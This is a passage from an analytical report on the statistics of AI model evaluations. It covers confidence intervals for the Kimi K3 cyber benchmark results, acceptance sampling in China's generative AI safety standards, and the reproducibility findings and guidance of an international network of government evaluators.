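Few testers could afford 1,740 tasks like those in ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley's average cost per run ranged from $0.77 for the cheapest model to $204 for Mythos Preview. At $204 per run, three runs on each of the 41 tasks cost about $25,000, and a single run on each of 1,740 tasks would cost about $355,000. Each new task also needs a suitable real bug, and the supply is limited.

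### Ten attempts at one network

A model that fails all ten attempts at The Last Ones might still have a true success rate of about a quarter. If that rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 26%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 26%. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

K3 completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate. The two best models whose weights are not public completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The interval for the model with 7 successes is 35% to 93%, which overlaps with K3's.

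Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, compares the two results directly. If the 8 successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur 2% of the time. For the model with 6 successes, the figure is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. K3 is probably less reliable than both models, but ten pass-or-fail attempts per model are only weak evidence of this, and choosing the two best results for comparison weakens it slightly more.

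Ten runs per model are too few to show whether a smaller gap is real. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same network in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Two models that each had a 25% chance of success per run would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons.

The average number of steps gives more information than a pass or a fail. K3 averaged 17 steps, but one run reached step 32, so the other nine averaged about 15. The institutes give no margin of error for these averages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier comparison on the same network, plots a band from each model's worst run to its best. This band should not be read as a confidence interval, because it tends to widen as testers add runs, while a confidence interval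 narrows.

The biggest limitation is that all ten runs took place on one network, so they cannot show how much K3's results would differ on other networks.

### How HiBayES handles small samples

UK AISI has developed HiBayES, a statistical method for expensive tests with little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual formulas need roughly 20 to 30 data points in each group of results, and it presents a method for evaluations with fewer than 20. The assessment of K3 does not mention HiBayES.

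HiBayES is a Bayesian method. The tester starts with a prior, which describes the success rates that are plausible before the test, and updates it with the test results. This produces a credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the prior and the statistical model. Many people wrongly think a confidence interval means the same thing.

HiBayES also borrows information between related groups of results, such as a model's scores in several subjects. It moves each group's estimate towards the average for similar groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. This is called partial pooling. In a simplified version, the weight on a group's own result is:

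weight = T²/(T² + s²)

T is the typical spread between groups and s is the standard error of the group's own result, both on the log-odds scale. The rest of the weight goes to the average of all the groups.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts in one subject, which makes s² about 0.4. If T is 1, those ten attempts get 71% of the weight. If T is 0.1, they get 2%, and the estimate comes almost entirely from the other subjects.

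HiBayES estimates the spread from the data, but it also needs a prior for the spread. In one of the paper's examples, that prior makes a spread above 0.2 (about 5 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%) unlikely. The example has 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, which were enough to outweigh the prior, so the model's estimates for the two subjects stayed far apart, at 47% and 84%. Ten attempts in each subject would have been too few to outweigh it.

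Priors about the success rate matter just as much. A calculation simpler than HiBayES, applied to K3's one success in ten, gives very different answers for three starting points:

| Prior | Estimate after 1 success in 10 | Upper 95% limit | Estimate after 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All success rates equally likely | 17% | 36% | 11% |
| Low, as if from 1 success in 10 earlier attempts | 10% | 23% | 10% |
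| High, as if from 6 successes in 10 earlier attempts | 35% | 53% | 15% |

With ten attempts, the estimate ranges from 10% to 35% depending on the prior. With a hundred, it ranges from 10% to 15%.

Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors are often criticized, but they reply that a tester has to state a prior openly, so others can challenge it. They recommend using mild priors and checking before the analysis that each one implies sensible results. They also suggest basing priors on past experience with models from the same developer. This is sensible within one institute but could cause disputes between rivals. If US testers based their prior for K3 on Moonshot's weaker earlier models, they would lower K3's estimate before it had attempted any tasks. US and Chinese testers could avoid such a dispute by agreeing on a prior in advance, or by each publishing results under several priors.

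Partial pooling also needs enough related results to pool. The paper's low-data example has ten attempts per task, but it covers 165 tasks and four models, with 11,650 results in total. On most of those tasks, a model either passed or failed every attempt, so the testers learned little more from ten attempts than they would have from one. Ten runs of K3 on one network provide much less data to pool.

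Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be risky in a comparison between countries. A model with little data has a wide interval, which can easily contain a well-tested model's narrow one. The two could then count as equivalent only because one of them hadn't been tested enough. A safer rule is to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and call them equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the smallest difference of interest in either direction.

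### What the published numbers support

The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is much too large to be due to chance. The institutes did not publish their intervals, but we can calculate the largest possible standard errors from the average scores. When each task is scored between 0 and 1, the variance is at most p(1 − p), where p is the average score. With 41 tasks, the standard error is therefore at most about 7.3 points for K3 and 6.7 points for the US average. If we assume that the two sets of scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard error of the gap is at most 9.9 points. This assumption is cautious because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. At its widest, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 25 to 63 points.

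This calculation treats the 41 tasks as independent, which is not quite true. Lee and Brumley found that the type of bug helps predict how far a publicly available model gets, so results on bugs of the same type are partly correlated. But the interval would reach zero only if the variance were more than five times larger, which is equivalent to having fewer than eight independent tasks.

The evidence that K3 beats GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is weaker. The gap is 7.8 points. If each model's scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be 8.7 points with no correlation between the two models' scores and 6.1 points with a correlation of 0.5. The gap would then be significant only if the correlation were high enough, and the institutes did not publish it. Other results favor K3. It got six steps further on average on The Last Ones, and Irregular's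 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, found it more consistent than GLM-5.2 in long sessions.

K3 did not reach the highest flag on any of the 41 tasks. If each task counts as one attempt, the upper limit on its success rate for similar tasks is about 7%. This does not show that K3 could never reach the highest flag, because the result also depends on elicitation. When Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts during a run, the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 reached a middle group of flags rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. In its earlier comparison, AISI said that its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tried to optimize their performance.

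Refusals probably explain little of the gap. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

Shen reported that K3 trails far behind the top US models in its "ability to launch cyberattacks", but the tests covered only part of that ability. All the ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. The institutes also published an overall cyber score for each model. K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks in more areas, so the institutes gave K3 a wider confidence interval. A wider interval can account for having fewer tasks, but not for whether K3 is better or worse in the areas they did not test. By contrast,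 CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber tasks.

The numbers do not show how many months K3 is behind. AISI's earlier comparison put two other Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and The Decoder wrote that K3's results fit this pattern. AISI estimated the lag by matching each open model with an older closed model that performed similarly. But two models can appear similar because the test is too small to separate them. AISI's main comparison used 70 tasks, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 15 points if v was 0.2. Because AISI ran five attempts per task, the detectable gap would be somewhat smaller.

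The scores also do not show what caused the gap. The Decoder suggested that they support a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Its reasoning was that Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, so those answers would be missing from the training data. But K3 would also score low if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training.

Moonshot has since announced a successor, K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A low ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro would therefore partly reflect Moonshot's safety choices and be a poor guide to how far behind Chinese developers are.

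## Sample sizes and pass marks in China's rules for generative AI

China's rules for generative AI services set out how to decide whether a model's answers are safe enough for the public, whereas the assessment of Kimi K3 estimated how far that model was behind others. A tester asks a set number of questions, counts the acceptable answers and compares the share with a pass mark. The rules do not require a margin of error, although chance affects whether a model passes just as it affects a score.

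### The tests and the pass marks

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Its predecessor was TC260-003, the cybersecurity standards committee's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Both support the procedure by which providers of public AI services file with regulators.

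The tests check a model's answers for 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as pornography and incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include leaked trade secrets, invasions of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it has no test for these frontier risks, which Chinese institutes cover in separate reports.

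Under GB/T 45654, the provider builds three banks of questions, and the tester draws questions from them at random. All the numbers of questions are minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Content, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
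| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. If a service also filters its answers, users should see fewer unacceptable ones than the score suggests.

The earlier document sets the same sample sizes and pass marks, except that it splits the software check in two. One check uses a list of keywords, and the other uses a classifier, a program that sorts answers into categories. Each check needs its own 1,000 questions and has a pass mark of 90%.

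The forerunner of GB/T 45654 presents the sample sizes as requirements. GB/T 45654 requires the 90% mark in its main text but puts the sample sizes, and the 95% and 5% marks for refusals, in an appendix. The Chinese original, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels this appendix as informative, so it describes reference methods. The whole standard is formally recommended rather than mandatory, according to the catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) from the standards seller ChineseStandard.net.

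### How likely a model is to pass

China's procedure is a form of acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. For example, a buyer of a large batch of light bulbs can test a random sample and accept the batch if few enough of the sampled bulbs fail. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes such a plan with two numbers, the sample size n and the largest acceptable number of failures c. In China's content test, n is 1,000 and c is 100.

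Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer with probability p, and its answers are independent. It passes if at least 900 of its 1,000 answers are acceptable:

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 900 to 1,000, of C(1000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions get acceptable answers. If p is 88%, the model gives 880 acceptable answers on average, with a standard error of about 10. To pass, it needs 20 more than average, which is about two standard errors. This happens about 3% of the time.

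| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing, 1,000 independent questions | Chance of passing, 500 questions each asked in two languages |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 89% | 17% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% | 54% |
| 91% | 88% | 81% |
| 92% | 99% | 95% |

Inspectors call a graph of these chances the operating characteristic curve. It shows the producer's risk, which is the chance of failing a good batch, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of passing a bad one. The most common targets for these risks are 5% and 10% respectively, according to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), a training text. By those targets, China's test reliably passes models with a true rate of 91.4% or more and reliably fails models with 88.7% or less. Between those rates, the result depends heavily on luck, and a model that exactly meets the 90% requirement fails 47% of the time.

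The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse has a 10% chance of passing, and a model that refuses 97% has a 98% chance. A model whose true rates exactly matched the pass marks in all four tests would pass them all about 9% of the time if the results were independent. A careful provider would therefore aim well above the pass marks.

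These calculations use the sample sizes in the appendix. A provider that tested only 200 questions could still argue that it met the requirement in the main text. A model with a true rate of 88% would then pass about 23% of the time instead of 3%.

### Related questions and uneven coverage

The two-language column in the table shows the effect of related questions. Under GB/T 45654, question banks should cover every language a service supports, so a provider might write 500 questions in Chinese and translate them into English. If the model's two answers to a question always matched, the 1,000-question test would be only as precise as one with 500 questions, so more bad models would pass and more good models would fail.

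The content bank is itself a limited sample. Suppose it has 2,000 questions and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Drawing 1,000 of them covers half the bank, so the result estimates the model's accuracy on the whole bank more precisely than the table implies. If 88% of the model's answers to the whole bank are acceptable, its chance of passing falls from about 3% to 0.4%. This extra precision applies only to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. It does not improve the estimate for questions outside the bank, which users can also ask.

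The 90% mark also applies to all the risks combined, with no separate pass mark for any one risk. The appendix suggests at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. A model that failed all 50 questions about terrorism in a bank of 2,000 but gave acceptable answers to 95% of the rest would have an overall rate of 92.6%, so it would pass almost every time. Reporting results for each risk would reveal the failure, but the samples would be small. A random draw of half the bank would include only about 10 questions on a risk that had 20.

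### When developers test themselves

TC260-003 lets a provider do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For an in-house assessment, the people responsible for the organization, the safety assessment and the legal part of that assessment must sign the report. The report must give a result for every provision ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable"), with supporting evidence. GB/T 45654 is written for providers, regulators and outside testers, but it has no such rules on signatures or reports.

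Signatures make somebody accountable, but a provider that tests itself still writes the questions, draws the sample and sets the criteria for an acceptable answer, so the test is not independent. Lenient marking can affect the result much more than chance does. If the checkers miss one in five unacceptable answers, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time appears to do so 90.4% of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 3% to 69%. A larger sample would raise that chance further.

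Neither document limits how many times a provider may take the test before reporting a result. A model with a true rate of 89% has a 17% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 60% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. A provider could also choose its sample size to suit its model. With 4,000 questions, a model at 91% would pass about 99% of the time and a model at 89% only 2% of the time, so a provider with a weak model would be more likely to pass with the minimum number of questions.

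Another danger is that developers may train a model on the questions used to test it. GB/T 45654 suggests that developers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard has no instruction to keep those questions out of the final test, where they would make the model look safer than it is on new questions. The appendix suggests updating the question banks at least once a month, which would help if the new questions were really different, but two models tested a few months apart would then face different questions.

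An outside tester could fix most of this by writing secret questions, marking the answers itself and announcing the sample size in advance. Regulators may already run such checks, since the standard is also meant as a reference for them. It is unclear how closely companies follow the rules, according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

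### Converting between pass marks and intervals

NIST AI 800-3 treats a test as a measurement that produces an estimate with an interval, while China's rules treat it as an inspection that leads to a decision. This difference has more to do with what the agencies have to do than with which country they are in. Chinese officials have to decide whether a service may go ahead, whereas CAISI cannot stop the release of a model and so has little use for a pass mark. US regulations use acceptance sampling too. For example, *7 CFR Part 43*, an agricultural regulation, defines the operating characteristic curve and the producer's risk.

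A reader can calculate a confidence interval for a Chinese result from just the number of questions and the number of acceptable answers. If a provider reports 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000, the result is 93%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from 91.4% to 94.6%. If the questions come in groups, the reader also needs the clustered standard error or the results for each group.

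A "pass" reported without the count still gives some information about the model's true rate. A model with a true rate below 88.3% would pass less than 5% of the time, so a pass in a properly run test supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 88.3%. By the same reasoning, a fail supports the claim that the rate is at most 91.4%. The count is much more informative than these limits, because a model at 91% and a model at 99% may both be reported only as a pass.

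To turn an interval into a pass or a fail, evaluators must decide how to treat results whose interval includes the pass mark. Suppose a US laboratory used the same questions and marking criteria and reported 91%, with an interval from 89.2% to 92.8%. The score is above the pass mark, but the interval extends below it.

Under China's rule, the model passes because only the score counts. Product testers call this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022) describes it as the company's default method, with test reports that give a pass or a fail without the uncertainty. China's approach is therefore ordinary practice in product testing, so the lack of an interval is not a sign of careless work.

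A regulator can also move the pass mark to allow for chance. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), an international guide, explains how to choose acceptance limits that balance the consumer's and the producer's risk. A regulator that wants less than a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 90% or lower would need to require 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. One that wants less than a 5% chance of failing a model that meets the requirement would accept 884. The US and Chinese governments could agree on this arithmetic and still choose different marks. If a government publishes its mark, others can see how much risk it will tolerate.

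The conversion accounts only for chance variation in the results. It cannot reconcile two tests that define an unacceptable answer differently, and a US tester would accept many of the political answers that fail in China. The formulas would work equally well for a test of coding or chemistry.

### Repeated runs in China's standard for large models

China also has a standard for measuring what models can do, which is closer to NIST's work. GB/T 45288.2-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), took effect on February 28, 2025. It covers 46 kinds of tasks involving text, images, audio and video, from mathematical reasoning to speech translation. Its drafters include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List, and companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba.

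The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability. The tester must run the test three times and report the average as the final result. The standard does not require a standard error, a confidence interval or even the spread between the three runs, and it does not list what a test report must include.

For tasks with a clear right answer, the standard mainly uses familiar measures such as accuracy. For open-ended tasks, people rate the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness, and give an overall rating. Testers must check how the ratings are distributed and whether they are consistent, but the standard does not specify how to calculate this or how much disagreement is acceptable. It also permits AI judges, suggests using several of them to cross-check results, and requires some human review.

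One of the eight qualities is whether the model gives consistent answers when testers repeat a question. This is close to W, the variation within an item that NIST's method measures. But the rating also reflects how a person judges the inconsistency, so it cannot replace W in the formulas.

The three runs are more useful, because they are enough to estimate W. Suppose a model averages 80% on 200 items, with the same values as in the earlier example (B = 0.12 and W = 0.04). The formulas give these 95% margins:

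- For generalized accuracy, the variance is 0.12/200 + 0.04/600, and the margin is 5.1 points.
- For benchmark accuracy, the variance is 0.04/600, and the margin is 1.6 points.

Two models with similar scores would still be hard to tell apart. If their results differed on one item in five, a single run of 200 items could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. Three runs would lower that threshold somewhat.

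A Chinese laboratory could therefore calculate NIST-style intervals without asking a model any more questions, if it kept the result of every run on every item. It could do this internally and publish only the score, the number of items and the two margins.

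## How a ten-member government network makes results repeatable

To repeat a test, another laboratory needs the prompts, the settings, the limits on the model and the program that marks the answers, as well as the number of questions and the margin of error. Since 2024, government testers have compared these details through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China does not belong to the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

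### How the Network came to focus on measurement

CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and the UK became coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members' joint tests had been about methods from the start, so the new name describes their existing work fairly well.

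In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that other testers should be able to repeat an evaluation and that results need estimates of uncertainty. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

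For the United States, the Network also has a political purpose. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is therefore unlikely to join soon, and a Chinese ministry might not want to cite the Network's documents. A Chinese laboratory could still follow the documents, since they are public and most of their advice is ordinary good laboratory practice.

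### One model, three institutes

The Network's pilot test, in October and November 2024, shows how far apart competent teams can end up. The US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. The pilot used three public benchmarks. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 has reading questions, some of them unanswerable, and MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The US institute ran MMMLU, and all three institutes ran the other two. Their scores on those two appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

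| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. To find out why, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that accepts only "42" marks the correct answer "42 apples" wrong, and a low token limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Both problems can lower the score regardless of how well the model does mathematics.

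The margins could not have explained a gap of this size. The write-up does not define them, but they match one standard error by the simple formula for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The UK's score is still 1.6 points below the US score, about two standard errors even if the scores are treated as independent. Because both institutes used the same questions and model, they probably missed some difference in procedure. The UK apparently used different worked examples, which is one possible cause of the remaining gap.

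The SQuAD2.0 F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, differ by up to 9.4 points, and no bug caused the gap. The US team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The US score is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK score is closer to what a user would get with a simple prompt. The institutes found it helpful to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

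### Why the same model can score differently twice

A laboratory that repeats its own test with the same settings will usually get a slightly different score, because the model picks its words partly at random. The Network measured this and several other effects in its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that use tools and work through a task in many steps). The members presented first results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report is Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

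The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part of the exercise. They gave two open models, which the report calls E and F, 40 professional-level tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In the standard setup, each model had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

| Change in procedure | Measured effect |
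|---|---|
| None: another full run of Intercode | Standard deviation of up to 5.5 points between runs |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by 39% of its value; no significant effect on Model F |
| Step-by-step prompt with one worked example, on Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.8%, Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
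| Python tool removed, on Intercode | Somewhat lower scores; token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |

Intercode scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so two laboratories that each ran the benchmark once could easily get scores 10 points apart by chance. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this variation, though the benefit leveled off after about five attempts. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the term "outcome consistency" for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task, and treat it as a property of the agent. An agent can be inconsistent on individual tasks and still have a reproducible average score.

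Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks its most likely next word. Companies that run models process customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two words are almost equally likely, that change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

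Companies can also store a model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory, a technique called quantization. Two laboratories that rent the same open model from different companies may therefore be testing slightly different versions of it. The Network warns about both batching and quantization in its guidance but gives no figures for how much either changes a score.

At higher settings, temperature has a different effect on different models. Model E tried more approaches as the temperature rose, but above 0.85 it solved fewer tasks. Model F could pick only from a short list of likely words, which may have protected it. A laboratory that recorded the temperature but not this limit would have left out something important. South Korea varied the temperature of another model from 0 to 1 in a test of fraud and data leaks, and found no significant effect. (The closing summary of the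 report swaps Models E and F by mistake.)

Seah and colleagues analyzed the hacking results with HiBayES, UK AISI's method for small samples. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for Model E, so the lower scores with the step-by-step prompt may be due to chance. They report that their intervals are still wide after ten attempts per task, and they tested only two models. Prompts may still matter in other tests, as the SQuAD2.0 results from the pilot suggest.

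A token limit lowers a score only if it stops a model that would have succeeded. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, so more tokens hardly helped. To find where extra tokens stop being useful, the testers rescored their completed runs under lower limits, counting a success only if the model had stayed within the limit. They found little benefit beyond 1 million tokens. A laboratory that used a high limit could rescore its runs in the same way to match another laboratory's lower limit, provided the limit does not affect how the model behaves. A time limit is harder to adjust for because the amount a model can do in a given time also depends on the speed of the computers.

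Faults in the test computers can lower scores too. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, and in at least one the model could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. Other laboratories with different network settings might have got better scores from the same models.

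### Graders and translations

The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with speakers of each language then checked an AI judge's verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

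The Japanese results show how much the choice of grader can change a comparison. On 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, human graders found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second, a gap of 12.8 percentage points. The judge found only 41 and 11, a gap of 7.5 points. Two governments that used different graders could therefore disagree about the gap between two models as well as about each score.

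The human graders could also see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. For the third exercise, the Network kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. That exercise included tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages, which Singapore again ran. The human graders disagreed with one judge on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. Some of the increase in disagreement is probably because an agent's long record of actions is harder to grade than a single answer. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

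Human graders also disagree with each other. In the second exercise, some models accidentally revealed a password by repeating it from the prompt. The Chinese-language grader counted this as a successful attack, but the English-language grader did not. US and Chinese testers would have to settle many such cases before a test, and a shared formula for the standard error would not help them do so.

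Translation also caused errors in the third exercise. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed for it, so the tool failed. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi were often unable to finish a harmful task, which could be mistaken for better safety.

For the second exercise's hacking tests, the members agreed on all prompts before they started, which sped up the review afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

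### The July 2026 guidance

The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks and use software to score the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI and NIST. Several of its recommendations would have prevented problems in the joint exercises.

Testers should split a benchmark into three parts that share no questions. They use 2 to 5 questions to see how the model behaves, about 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They should not look at the final questions until they finish tuning.

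Without this split, a team can mistake luck for a better prompt. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70% with all of them. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would be about 79% on average, and the team would report a 9-point improvement that did not exist. Because the prompts are tested on the same questions, the scores would be partly correlated and the false improvement would be smaller. But a team that tried more prompts would still tend to report a higher score.

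The split makes the final score on a short test much less precise. Only about 40 to 60 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would remain for the final score, and the margin of error for a model that scores 80% would grow from 5.6 points to between 10 and 12. ExploitBench would have 8 to 12 tasks left. The Network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each part matters more. For a short benchmark, it would often make more sense to tune on other public questions of the same kind and save nearly all of the benchmark for the final test. Two laboratories comparing scores would also need to agree on the split so that they use the same final questions.

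The guidance suggests giving tests three-part version numbers, such as v1.0.0. The first part changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Correcting the file name in the Intercode task would change v1.0.0 to v1.0.1, so readers would know that scores from before and after the correction might differ.

Testers should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test computer, and the judge's reasoning. With each log, they should record the model version, the company that ran the model, the exact code version, all the settings, including whether safeguards were on, and whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final score. The token calculation in the agent exercise was possible only because the testers had kept such records.

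**Comparison with published scores.** A company may run a model badly, for example with too much quantization. To catch this, the guidance tells testers to compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate any large difference. This check is useful, but it could introduce a bias if testers look for mistakes only when their score is lower than the developer's, because they will fix errors that lower the score and miss errors that raise it. US and Chinese testers could each suspect the other of this, so they should investigate differences in both directions.

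**Preregistration** means that testers write down and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. The three institutes in the pilot had already discussed this as a way to avoid later confusion. The guidance calls it best practice but defines it only in the glossary. It would be especially useful for tests with a pass mark, because a Chinese provider that had to register its sample size and number of attempts could not quietly repeat a test until its model passed.

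Under the guidance, testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may give each model its own prompts if they want to measure its best performance. This is sensible, because a prompt that suits an American model might make a Chinese one look weak. But each team then has to put similar effort into every model's prompts, and the guidance does not explain how to measure that effort.

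### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two laboratories could follow it closely, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The guidance also leaves out the design of new tests, assessments by experts, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

Its scope also excludes agents, although the Network says many of the practices apply to them too. This is a large gap, because the cyber tests of Kimi K3 tested an agent. After the Seoul meeting, the members planned to work on further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

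The guidance also excludes red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, and specifically rules out automated tests of refusals. It therefore does not cover the refusal tests in China's GB/T 45654. It better fits GB/T 45288.2, the Chinese standard for measuring what models can do, which already requires three runs. Users of that standard could add version numbers, logs and a separate set of questions for tuning without changing the runs.

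### Practices that need no access to the other side

Most of these practices involve only a laboratory's own tests. Without seeing the other country's models or questions, a US or Chinese institute could number its versions, keep its logs, set aside final questions, record its settings, register its plans and check its AI judge against human graders. Each side could then tell the other which practices it had followed, although the other would have to trust that the account was accurate.

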